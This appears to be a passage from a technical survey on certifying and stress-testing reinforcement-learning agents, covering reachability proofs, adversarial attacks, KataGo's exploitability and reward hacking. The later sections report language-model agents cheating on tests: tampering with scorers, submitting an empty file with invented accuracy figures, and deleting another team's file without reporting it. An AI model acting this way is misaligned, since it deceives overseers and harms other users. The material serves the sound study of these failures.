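Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an older branch of control theory that also relies on a value function. The sign of the value shows whether the system can reach a given set of states. Engineers use this to check that the system can reach a goal, or to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers methods that learn this value function together with a policy.

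A learned value function contains errors, and near zero even a small error can change the sign. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, show how to allow for this. The true value function satisfies an equation that links each state's value to the value one time step later. A solver can find an upper limit ς on how far the learned function departs from that equation anywhere. If e is the largest error in the learned values, then

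e ≤ ς + γe, and therefore e ≤ ς/(1 − γ)

The engineer can trust the sign of any learned value that is more than e from zero, so a state can reach the set if its value is below −e and can't if its value is above e.

The researchers tested the method on a cart that moves along a line. The state is the cart's position and velocity, both between −2.5 and 2.5, and the target is any position within 0.5 of the centre. With their time step, γ is 0.951, so the formula would multiply the solver's limit by about 20. They used a continuous-time version of the equation instead, where the multiplier is 1. Using the solver dReal, they proved that the learned function departs from this equation by at most 0.1 throughout the region.

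A tolerance of 0.1 is large here, because the true values lie between −0.5 and 0. With this tolerance, the certificate can't show that any state in this test is *unable* to reach the target, because the true value is never positive and a learned value within 0.1 of it never exceeds 0.1. An engineer would need that half of the method if the target were a hazard.

The published check also doesn't limit the error at the edges of the region. A cart at position 2.5 with a speed of 2.5, for example, leaves the region whatever the policy does, so its value depends on what happens outside. The learned values may well be accurate anyway, since a separate numerical solution differed from them by only about 0.01.

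This work builds on *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), which used the same solver to check and repair networks that learn reachability values. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) extends the theory to another common form of value function. It tests the theory on a similar cart problem and on a model car that has to avoid an area, but does not certify a policy.

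### Barriers from sampled episodes

A solver needs equations, which an engineer may not have. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) instead fits barrier functions to test episodes. The result looks like a formal certificate, but its guarantee is statistical.

Their agent learns from camera images. A network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and the barrier is a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers run the policy for N episodes and count the k that break the safety rule. A theorem from an area called scenario optimisation then limits the true rate of violations, with confidence 1 − δ, to roughly

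[ m + √(2m ln(1/δ)) ] / N, where m = k + d − 1

and d is the number of adjustable parameters in the barrier. In effect, each extra parameter counts as one more violation. With 1,000 episodes, 50 violations, 11 parameters and δ = 0.001, the limit is 8.9%. Simply counting the violations would give about 8.0%.

The barrier is meant to show which states are risky. Prashant and Easwaran fit one strict barrier and one lenient one, and treat the states between them as doubtful. They then continue training from starting points that tend to lead to those states. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the violation rate, based on 1,000 episodes. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Ant is a four-legged robot.

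| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Extra training on doubtful states | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |
| Extra ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Curriculum adversarial training, the closest rival | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |

The targeted training clearly helped and also raised the average reward. But an upper bound of 15% would be unacceptable for most dangerous tasks. The ranges are also wide for 1,000 episodes. If 100 of them broke the rule, the simple inequality would put the true rate between 7% and 14%, with 99.9% confidence in each limit. The method is therefore better for guiding further training than for certifying a policy.

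The guarantee also assumes that episodes in deployment will resemble those in the test. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, but they also list differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

### When the assumptions fail

A formal certificate is a proof about equations, so it fails if the equations are wrong. Suppose the gap in the tank grows by 80% per step instead of 20%. The same policy then gives

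f(x) = 1.8x − 0.7x = 1.1x

and a gap that starts at 2 passes the danger line of 3 after five steps. Nothing in the original proof was incorrect. An engineer who doubts the growth rate can prove the conditions for a range of rates instead, and this policy is safe for any growth up to 70%. The cost is that a wider range may leave no policy that passes.

A proof about a learned policy needs a model of the system, even if training didn't. The cart's value function came from reinforcement learning, which can work without equations of motion, but dReal needed those equations to check it. The spacecraft proof uses a linear approximation of orbital motion and treats the thrusters as perfect. Test runs on the real system need no model, so they are a good way to find errors in one, but runs in a simulator share the simulator's errors.

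The certificates for the tank, the spacecraft and the cart also assume that the policy receives the true state. If the tank's sensor reads 2.5 too high, the policy keeps pumping out liquid to correct a gap that isn't there. Starting from a perfect level, the tank reaches an unsafe gap of −3.1 after three steps. A proof can allow for sensor errors up to a stated size, but missing information is harder to handle. For example, the observations of the dissertation's pipeline agent don't distinguish a fresh coating from one about to wear out, so any certificate based on them would have to hold for both.

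The last obstacle is size, because older methods calculate the value at every point of a grid, and the grid quickly becomes too large. With 100 points per dimension, the spacecraft's state, which takes four numbers to describe, requires 100 million points, and a drone with 12 would require 10²⁴. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* notes that neural networks scale better than grids but leave the safe region unverified.

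Solvers avoid the grid, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Each unit in the spacecraft's networks is either on or off, and a complete check has to cover every combination. The controller has 40 hidden units and the certificate has 60, and the certificate appears twice in the condition, once for each of two successive states. That makes 160 units and about 10⁴⁸ combinations, though the solver rules out most of them in large groups. The actor in Tasdighi and colleagues' experiments has more than 500 hidden units, so this kind of proof is unlikely for their humanoid soon, but the test-run bounds work for it without change.

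One compromise is to certify only a small area around the current state while the system runs. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) offers two methods for doing this. The researchers tested the approach on a real racing drone with a 12-dimensional state and on a simulated ten-dimensional highway manoeuvre. The check shows whether the drone is safe from its current state, but not whether it will be safe on every flight. If the check fails in mid-air, a fallback has to take over.

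## Disturbances and deliberate attacks

The tank controller with the faulty sensor followed its policy exactly and still reached an unsafe level. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for such errors during training. It looks for the policy with the best worst case over the designer's set U of possible disturbances:

choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, u) over all u in U

The formula describes a game against an opponent who knows the policy and picks the most harmful disturbance in U. Real disturbances may come from wear or bad weather rather than an attacker, but a policy that does well against this opponent does at least as well under any other disturbance in U.

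A false sensor reading affects the observation, so the agent acts on the reading while the environment continues from the true state. A worn valve affects the action, because the valve does something other than what the agent chose. Faster wear in the machine itself affects the dynamics, or transition probabilities. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that the same worst-case formula can also cover uncertainty about the reward.

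### An environment that responds differently

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. At each step the agent can run a working machine fast, which earns 10, or slowly, which earns 7. A broken machine costs 20 to repair and works again at the next step. Tests suggest that the machine breaks in 10% of fast steps and 2% of slow ones, but the engineers are only sure that the true rates are no higher than 30% and 5%.

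If the machine breaks with probability p and earns r while it works, then with a discount of 0.9

V(working) = r + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × V(working) + p × V(broken)]

V(broken) = −20 + 0.9 × V(working)

A working machine is worth more than a broken one, so the opponent always picks the highest p in the set. Solving the equations gives the value of a working machine under each policy:

| Policy | Breaks as often as the tests suggest | Breaks as often as possible |
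|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 75.2 | 36.2 |
| Always slow | 65.2 | 58.4 |

Ordinary training produces the fast policy, while robust training produces the slow one, which earns 10 less if the tests were right and 22 more in the worst case.

With more states and actions, the agent can solve the problem by updating one state at a time. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give the rule as a robust version of the usual equation for action values:

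Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (lowest average of V(s′) that the set allows for s and a)

This works only if the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. Researchers call such a set rectangular.

Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a supplier delivered one of two oils, and nobody knows which. With the first, the machine breaks in 30% of summer steps and 10% of winter steps, and with the second, the rates are reversed. The same oil stays in the machine all year, so if the seasons are equally long, the average is 20% either way. An opponent who picks the oil must consider both seasons together, so the agent can't work out the worst case for summer separately from winter. With many linked states, the number of combinations grows very quickly. Xu and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means that nobody knows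 an efficient method for every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A rectangular set ignores the link, so the opponent may use the first oil in summer and the second in winter, and the machine breaks in 30% of steps all year. This makes the calculation easy, and at least one best policy takes a fixed action in each state. But the agent may be too cautious because it prepares for a year that can't happen. A looser assumption lets the opponent choose separately for each state but not for each action, and the best policy may then need to choose actions at random. Other sets reduce the excess caution by allowing limited links between states.

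Learning a robust policy from experience is harder still, because the agent trains in the ordinary environment but has to do well in the worst one, and the transitions that matter most may rarely occur in training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total shortfall from the best robust policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. The proof assumes that every transition in the worst environment also occurs in the ordinary one, so it can cover a valve that sticks more often than it did in training, but not one that never stuck in training.

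### Blocked actions

An opponent can greatly weaken an agent just by removing some of the actions available to it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on agents that had learned by playing against themselves, mostly in versions of Leduc, a small poker game. Removing carefully chosen actions hurt the agents 2.2 times as much as removing actions at random in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training, and attacks designed for one agent also worked on others. An engineer who tests an agent only with random faults may therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

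### Small errors in the observations

Most research on robustness concerns false observations. The first attacks on deep agents used a method from image recognition, changing every pixel slightly to make the agent less likely to choose its best action. Other attackers planned a sequence of bad actions, then altered the images to make the agent take them. Later attackers trained a second agent to choose the disturbances and rewarded it for the first agent's losses.

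In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a standard form, the state-adversarial decision process. At each step, an opponent shows the agent a false state h(s) in place of the true state s, changing each number by at most ε. The agent draws its action from π(·|h(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on s.

One defence is to make the policy change little within a small region, or ball, around each state. Suppose an agent decides whether to coat a pipe, and the probability that it does so is 1/(1 + e^−k(x − 0.6)), where x is the measured depth of corrosion. With k = 100, the agent switches sharply from not coating to coating around 0.6. If the true depth is 0.6, a reading that is 0.02 too low cuts the probability of coating from 50% to 12%. With k = 10, the same error cuts it only to 45%. But a steadier policy can perform worse when the sensors work. At a depth of 0.7, the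 policy with k = 10 coats the pipe only 73% of the time, while the policy with k = 100 almost always does.

The theory behind the defence limits how much return an attack can cost. If π_wc is the policy that results when the opponent disturbs the observations as harmfully as possible, then

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2R / (1 − γ)²] × average of D(π, π_wc)

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D is the total variation distance, which for two actions is simply the change in the probability of either one (0.38 for the sharp policy above and 0.05 for the gentle one). The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 20,000, but no two policies can differ in return by more than 200. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless D averages less than 0.01.

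It is still useful as a training signal. The training loss becomes

ordinary loss + λ × average over visited states of the largest D within the ball

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The algorithm can't try every point in the ball, so it calculates limits on the network's output instead. If a unit computes 2x − 3y and each input may be off by 0.1, its output can be off by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Carrying such limits through every layer gives a range for the policy's output. The range may be wider than necessary, but it never leaves out a possible value.

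### Robustness as a constraint

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect this penalty, which they call SA, with two later defences. Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives good actions their lowest possible probability within the ball and bad actions their highest. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return under attack, and favours actions with high estimates. Andam and colleagues derive a bound on the loss from an attack for each method, and the SA penalty appears in both bounds. This explains why adding the penalty to either method had improved results in earlier work.

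Their RaC methods treat robustness like a cost budget. The designer can set a tolerance, such as a 20% loss of return under attack, and training adjusts λ to meet it, as in the Lagrangian method. One variant, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the worst case never get worse from one update to the next.

The tests used three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The opponent could change each observed number by up to 0.15 for the cheetah, 0.075 for the hopper and 0.05 for the walker. The table gives each agent's normal return, followed by its return against the most damaging of three families of attack.

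| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
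| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

Adding the SA penalty helped Radial and WocaR-RL on every robot, and a RaC method had the highest return under attack on each one. The hopper remained fragile with every method.

Training aims to keep the loss of return within the tolerance but does not guarantee it. The best hopper agent, trained with a tolerance of 20%, lost 43% of its return, and the best walker agent, trained with 10%, lost 17%. The comparison is rough because the tolerance applies to discounted return during training. Andam and colleagues leave one term out of their bounds to keep training stable, and acknowledge that this can let the loss exceed the tolerance.

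For each method and robot, the researchers trained agents with many settings and reported the one that did best under attack, so an operator who trains only one agent should expect it to do worse.

The tests used 2,328 separately trained or tuned attackers for each agent, whereas earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The attacks on one agent took about 1,400 processor-hours, while training an agent took two to three hours. The number of attackers matters because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was poor. Even 2,328 failures would not prove that no successful attack exists. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes the resulting cycle, in which researchers propose a defence against known attacks and others break it with a new attack.

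### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Policy smoothing can end this cycle, at least for small disturbances. The agent adds random noise to every observation before it chooses an action, both in training and after deployment. The noise makes a slightly altered observation harder to distinguish from a true one, so researchers can prove a lower bound on the return.

The proof is easiest to see with a single observation. Let the noise follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and suppose the agent succeeds with probability p. In the worst case, it succeeds whenever the noisy reading falls below some cut-off, and the cut-off is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the true value. (Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve produces a value less than z standard deviations above its mean.) An attacker who raises the reading by ε moves the whole curve ε/σ standard deviations closer to the cut-off.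 So

probability of success under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement of successes and failures would lose more.

Suppose an agent with σ = 0.2 balances a pole for all 200 steps in 95% of episodes. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.2, it still does so in at least 74% of episodes. If each step earns 1, the average return under attack is at least 0.74 × 200 = 148. Repeating the calculation for lower scores, such as 100 or 150 steps, raises this bound by including reward from episodes that end early.

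This argument comes from image classification, where the attacker has to change the picture before the noise is drawn, so the curve moves but keeps its shape. An attacker in a control task can watch the episode unfold, wait until the noise happens to push the pole's reading the wrong way, and then push it further. The attacker's later changes depend on the earlier noise, so the whole sequence of observations no longer follows a shifted bell curve. In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that an attacker who reacts to events can't push the probability of success below the limit for one who spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. In that case, every later step contains only ordinary noise, so the image formula applies again.

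The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the budget ε covers the attacker's changes over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows an error of only 0.014 per step. A sensor that reads 0.05 too high at every step requires a budget of 0.71, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success from 74% to 3%. The agent may well cope with such a sensor, but the proof doesn't show it.

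In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) bound the average return directly. The 2021 method records only how often an episode passes each of a few score thresholds. Their method, ReCePS, uses the full returns and finds the lowest average that any disturbance within the budget could produce, which standard software can calculate. They ran 1,000 noisy episodes to set up the calculation and 10,000 more to compute a bound with 99% confidence. The bounds were tighter than those of the 2021 method on pole balancing and on the Atari road-crossing game Freeway, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased.

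ReCePS also covers other kinds of attack budget, such as the number of actions an attacker may change. For that guarantee, the agent must sometimes choose the action it considers worst, which it did with a probability of 16% or 30% in the pole-balancing test. Few operators would accept an agent that deliberately makes mistakes that often, even with a certificate. Adding noise to the observations has a similar but milder drawback, and Mu and colleagues found that too much noise lowered the return.

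### A champion that loses to a weak player

In a shared environment, another agent can attack a learned agent through ordinary behaviour, without tampering with anything. The most striking examples come from the board game Go.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each with a two-stone advantage. Shin won 2–1. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that experts had expected him to lose even with that advantage. In the deciding game he avoided fights and protected his territory, which is a sound way to use a lead rather than a trick.

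A much weaker player can beat the Go program KataGo by tricking it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed positions to that network but did not use its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. The new adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more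 than KataGo needs to beat the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Training it took less than 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lose to almost any club player. KataGo's record against strong opponents therefore did not reveal its weakness. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

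In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had already added ring positions to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to see whether KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board through small local patches, was at fault. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the results, along with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

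| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
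| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. The other attacks all use rings, and a human player would hardly notice the differences between them. After nine rounds the defender beat every earlier attacker, but it had learned to recognise only those particular rings. A new attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power to beat it.

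The defences did make attacks harder. Against a deeper search, the fresh attacker won 4% of games, compared with 97% for the original attack at the same depth. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the gaps, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Having ruled out the network type as the cause of the weakness, they suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

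KataGo's first official version with transformer support came out in July 2026, and the project plans to move its main training to transformers. The new networks are stronger in ordinary play, but the 78% in the table is a reason to test them against new attackers before assuming they are also harder to trick.

Training against a varied population of opponents is often suggested, and it helps up to a point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several such methods in a fighting game. Nearly all produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but an attacker trained for the purpose beat every one of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-playing agents that were evenly matched against each other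 differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a tournament between the agents would not have revealed it.

### Are small disturbances worth defending against?

Real faults, such as a stuck sensor, a camera covered in mud or a wire connected to the wrong terminal, seldom look like a small change to every reading. A sensor stuck at zero may be wrong by far more than 0.15, and then no guarantee for the ball applies. Such guarantees don't cover the Go attacks either, because KataGo received every position correctly. On this view, much of the research solves a problem chosen because its mathematics is convenient.

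The objection is right about what the guarantees cover, but small errors also occur in practice. Every instrument has a stated accuracy, and a designer can set ε to match it. The walker whose score fell from 6,129 to 401 when no reading changed by more than 0.05 had looked like one of the best agents in the comparison. Its normal score depended on details that a slightly less accurate sensor might miss. Random errors are much less harmful than deliberately chosen ones, so the agent might work well for years, but an operator can't tell that from its normal score.

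Large faults need their own entries in the set U. A system with 12 sensors has 12 possible single failures and 66 possible double failures, few enough to simulate all of them in training. This training protects the agent only against the listed faults. For other faults, the operator needs an alarm and a fallback, as with a shield whose model may be incomplete.

The other common complaint is that robustness lowers ordinary performance. The hopper agent with the highest return under attack earned 26% less in normal conditions than the best agent trained with the SA penalty alone. This drop isn't inevitable, since the cheetah agent with the highest normal return was also a RaC agent and kept nearly two thirds of that return under attack. Where robustness does lower normal performance, it may not be worth the loss. In the two-state example, the slow policy has the better average only if the worst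 case is more than about 31% likely, so an operator who cares about average return and considers the worst case a remote possibility should run the machine fast.

That calculation fails against a deliberate attacker, who can cause the worst case whenever it helps them. The ring attack would be harmless if KataGo met such positions only by chance, but an opponent who knows the attack can use it in every game. Operators who face attackers should therefore judge an agent by its worst case and make that worst case hard to find. The Go adversaries had to practise against a frozen copy of their target, so limiting access and updating the agent regularly would slow an attacker down. Secrecy alone isn't enough, because the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program, which it had never seen in training.

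## When the reward or the environment is not what was assumed

In Go, the rules define a win, so a program that learns to win is doing what its developers want. Few practical tasks are so well defined. A pipeline operator wants a safe and affordable gas supply for decades, and a designer has to express that as a numerical reward for each month. Xu and colleagues set this problem aside in their survey by assuming human preferences are given.

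Most of the bounds and certificates described so far concern the return or a stated list of unsafe events. Concluding from a bound on the return that an agent will do what people want takes three premises:

1. The policy's expected return is high enough under the conditions of the test.
2. Policies with higher returns are better for the people concerned.
3. The conditions of use resemble those of the test.

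Statistics and proofs can support a claim about the return an agent achieves, but not the claim that this return was the right thing to measure. More data only makes the estimate of the return more precise.

The second premise also has to hold for the unusual policies that training finds, not just for typical ones. Suppose an engineer scores 1,000 candidate policies, and each score is the policy's true worth plus an error caused by flaws in the reward. If true worth and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, scores and true worth have a fairly strong correlation of 0.71. But the top candidate will score about 4.6 on average, and only half of that will be true worth. Testing it on fresh episodes would expose a score that was high by chance, but not this error, because the same flawed reward scores the new episodes.

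### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues consider standard actor-critic methods prone to it, including PPO and soft actor-critic.

A classic example comes from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who taught a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal in 1998. To help it learn, they rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. In simplified form, the reward for each step was

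r = max(0, old distance to goal − new distance to goal)

The agent learned to ride the bicycle in circles near its starting point. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle up to 60 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, and the agent isn't penalized for moving away during the other half. If the goal is a kilometre away and later rewards count in full, 17 laps earn more reward than riding straight there.

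Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and pays a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potentials cancel out except for that of the starting state (if the final state has a potential of zero). The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. However, this protects only against a badly chosen bonus, and if the main reward is wrong, the policy that maximizes it will still be wrong.

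Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki bans known hazards outright because of such loopholes. But an expert has to draw up the hazard zones, so a ban doesn't help with hazards the expert didn't foresee.

Her own reward function has a different kind of flaw. An owner who replaces a pipe goes on earning from the new one, but in her simulator replacement ends the episode and all income stops. For a sound pipe that would earn 315 with routine recoating, replacement should cost about 160, but the simulator makes it cost about 475. This doesn't change the best policy, because coating is still the better choice. But it makes the behaviour policy, which replaces pipes at random, look worse than it is. Part of the new policy's advantage therefore comes from this error, which no confidence bound on the return would reveal.

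### Language-model agents that cheat

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and operate software, often rewarding them for passing automated tests. The agents sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often this happens in 20 models. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

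*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

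| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
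| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

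These rates describe 25 chosen scenarios, not everyday work, and a model's rate can change greatly with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When the agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments changed what the agents had read, not their training. A company that tests one agent in isolation may therefore misjudge how a team of them will behave.

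Detection is also imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable only for the planted loopholes.

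### How much of this comes from training?

The Gray Swan scores can't be used to answer this question because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and the table doesn't include a version of any of them trained without reinforcement learning. Comparisons of related models are better suited to answering it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. The models were tested in eight settings designed to tempt them to cheat. In one, an agent has to answer a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the agent knows that the grader checks only the answer's format. Inventing an answer without mentioning the empty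 file counts as cheating. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

The second model in each of the four pairs cheated more than the first, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This suggests that training matters, since coding was a large part of the models' training. But some of the earlier models could not cheat in the harder settings because they struggled to make any progress there. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to cheat.

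Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly on example answers, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the base model, cheated in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a prediction model in five steps. It read the checking program, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

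Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' training after the base stage differed in more than reinforcement learning. The sample is also small. Each model received 180 tasks, 40 of them single and the rest in 35 chains of up to seven, and the two percentages correspond to 1 and 25 cheats. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, but the 0.6% is very imprecise.

A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model with different seeds, some on tasks with loopholes and some on the same tasks with the loopholes removed. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports a link between reinforcement learning and cheating, but not an estimate of its size. A high rate of cheating is also not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of the 13 models Thaman tested, never cheated, although models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks cheated more on harder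 versions.

Closing loopholes is often easier than changing the agent. When Thaman removed opportunities to cheat, such as access to the grader's files, the cheating rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also greatly reduced cheating by letting the model give up on an impossible task or by telling it not to use a specific loophole, but some cheating remained. Telling the model to avoid a loophole also requires the designer to know about it already.

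### New conditions and worst conditions

The third premise concerns the environment. An agent generalises if it performs well in conditions it did not meet in training. If e is an environment, such as a city, and the agent will meet environments with probabilities P(e), the relevant quantity is

average of J(π, e) over environments drawn from P

Robustness is measured by the lowest value over a set of possible disturbances instead of this average, so the policy that generalises best may not be the most robust. Suppose one delivery robot earns 90 in 19 of 20 cities and nothing in the last, where snow covers its sensors, while a slower robot earns 70 everywhere. The first generalises better, with an average of 85.5, but the slower one is more robust because its lowest score is 70 rather than 0.

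Xu and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, distributionally robust learning, in which the opponent can change the probabilities within limits but can't choose the environment outright. If the opponent can raise the share of snowy cities from 5% to 15%, the first robot still averages 76.5. The slower robot is better only when the share can rise above about 22%.

No one can test an agent in every future environment, so evidence of generalisation comes from environments held back from training. Results from these environments are evidence about future ones only if both differ from the training environments in the same ways.

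### The coin at the end of the level

In a new environment, an agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must get past obstacles to collect a coin. The agent received a reward only for collecting the coin, as the researchers wanted, but the coin was at the far right of every training level.

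They then tested the agent in levels with the coin in random places. It still avoided enemies and jumped over pits, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training could favour one over the other. Training or testing on more levels of the same kind would not have helped. A statistical certificate based on such tests would have been correct only for levels with the coin at the far right.

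Reward hacking is harder to detect from the return than the CoinRun agent's failure. An agent that exploits a flawed reward keeps earning a high return, so the recorded return looks healthy. The CoinRun agent had a sound reward and stopped earning it, so an operator who could still measure the reward after deployment would soon notice the drop. For a pipeline that takes years to fail, though, the return might drop too late for the operator to prevent the failure.

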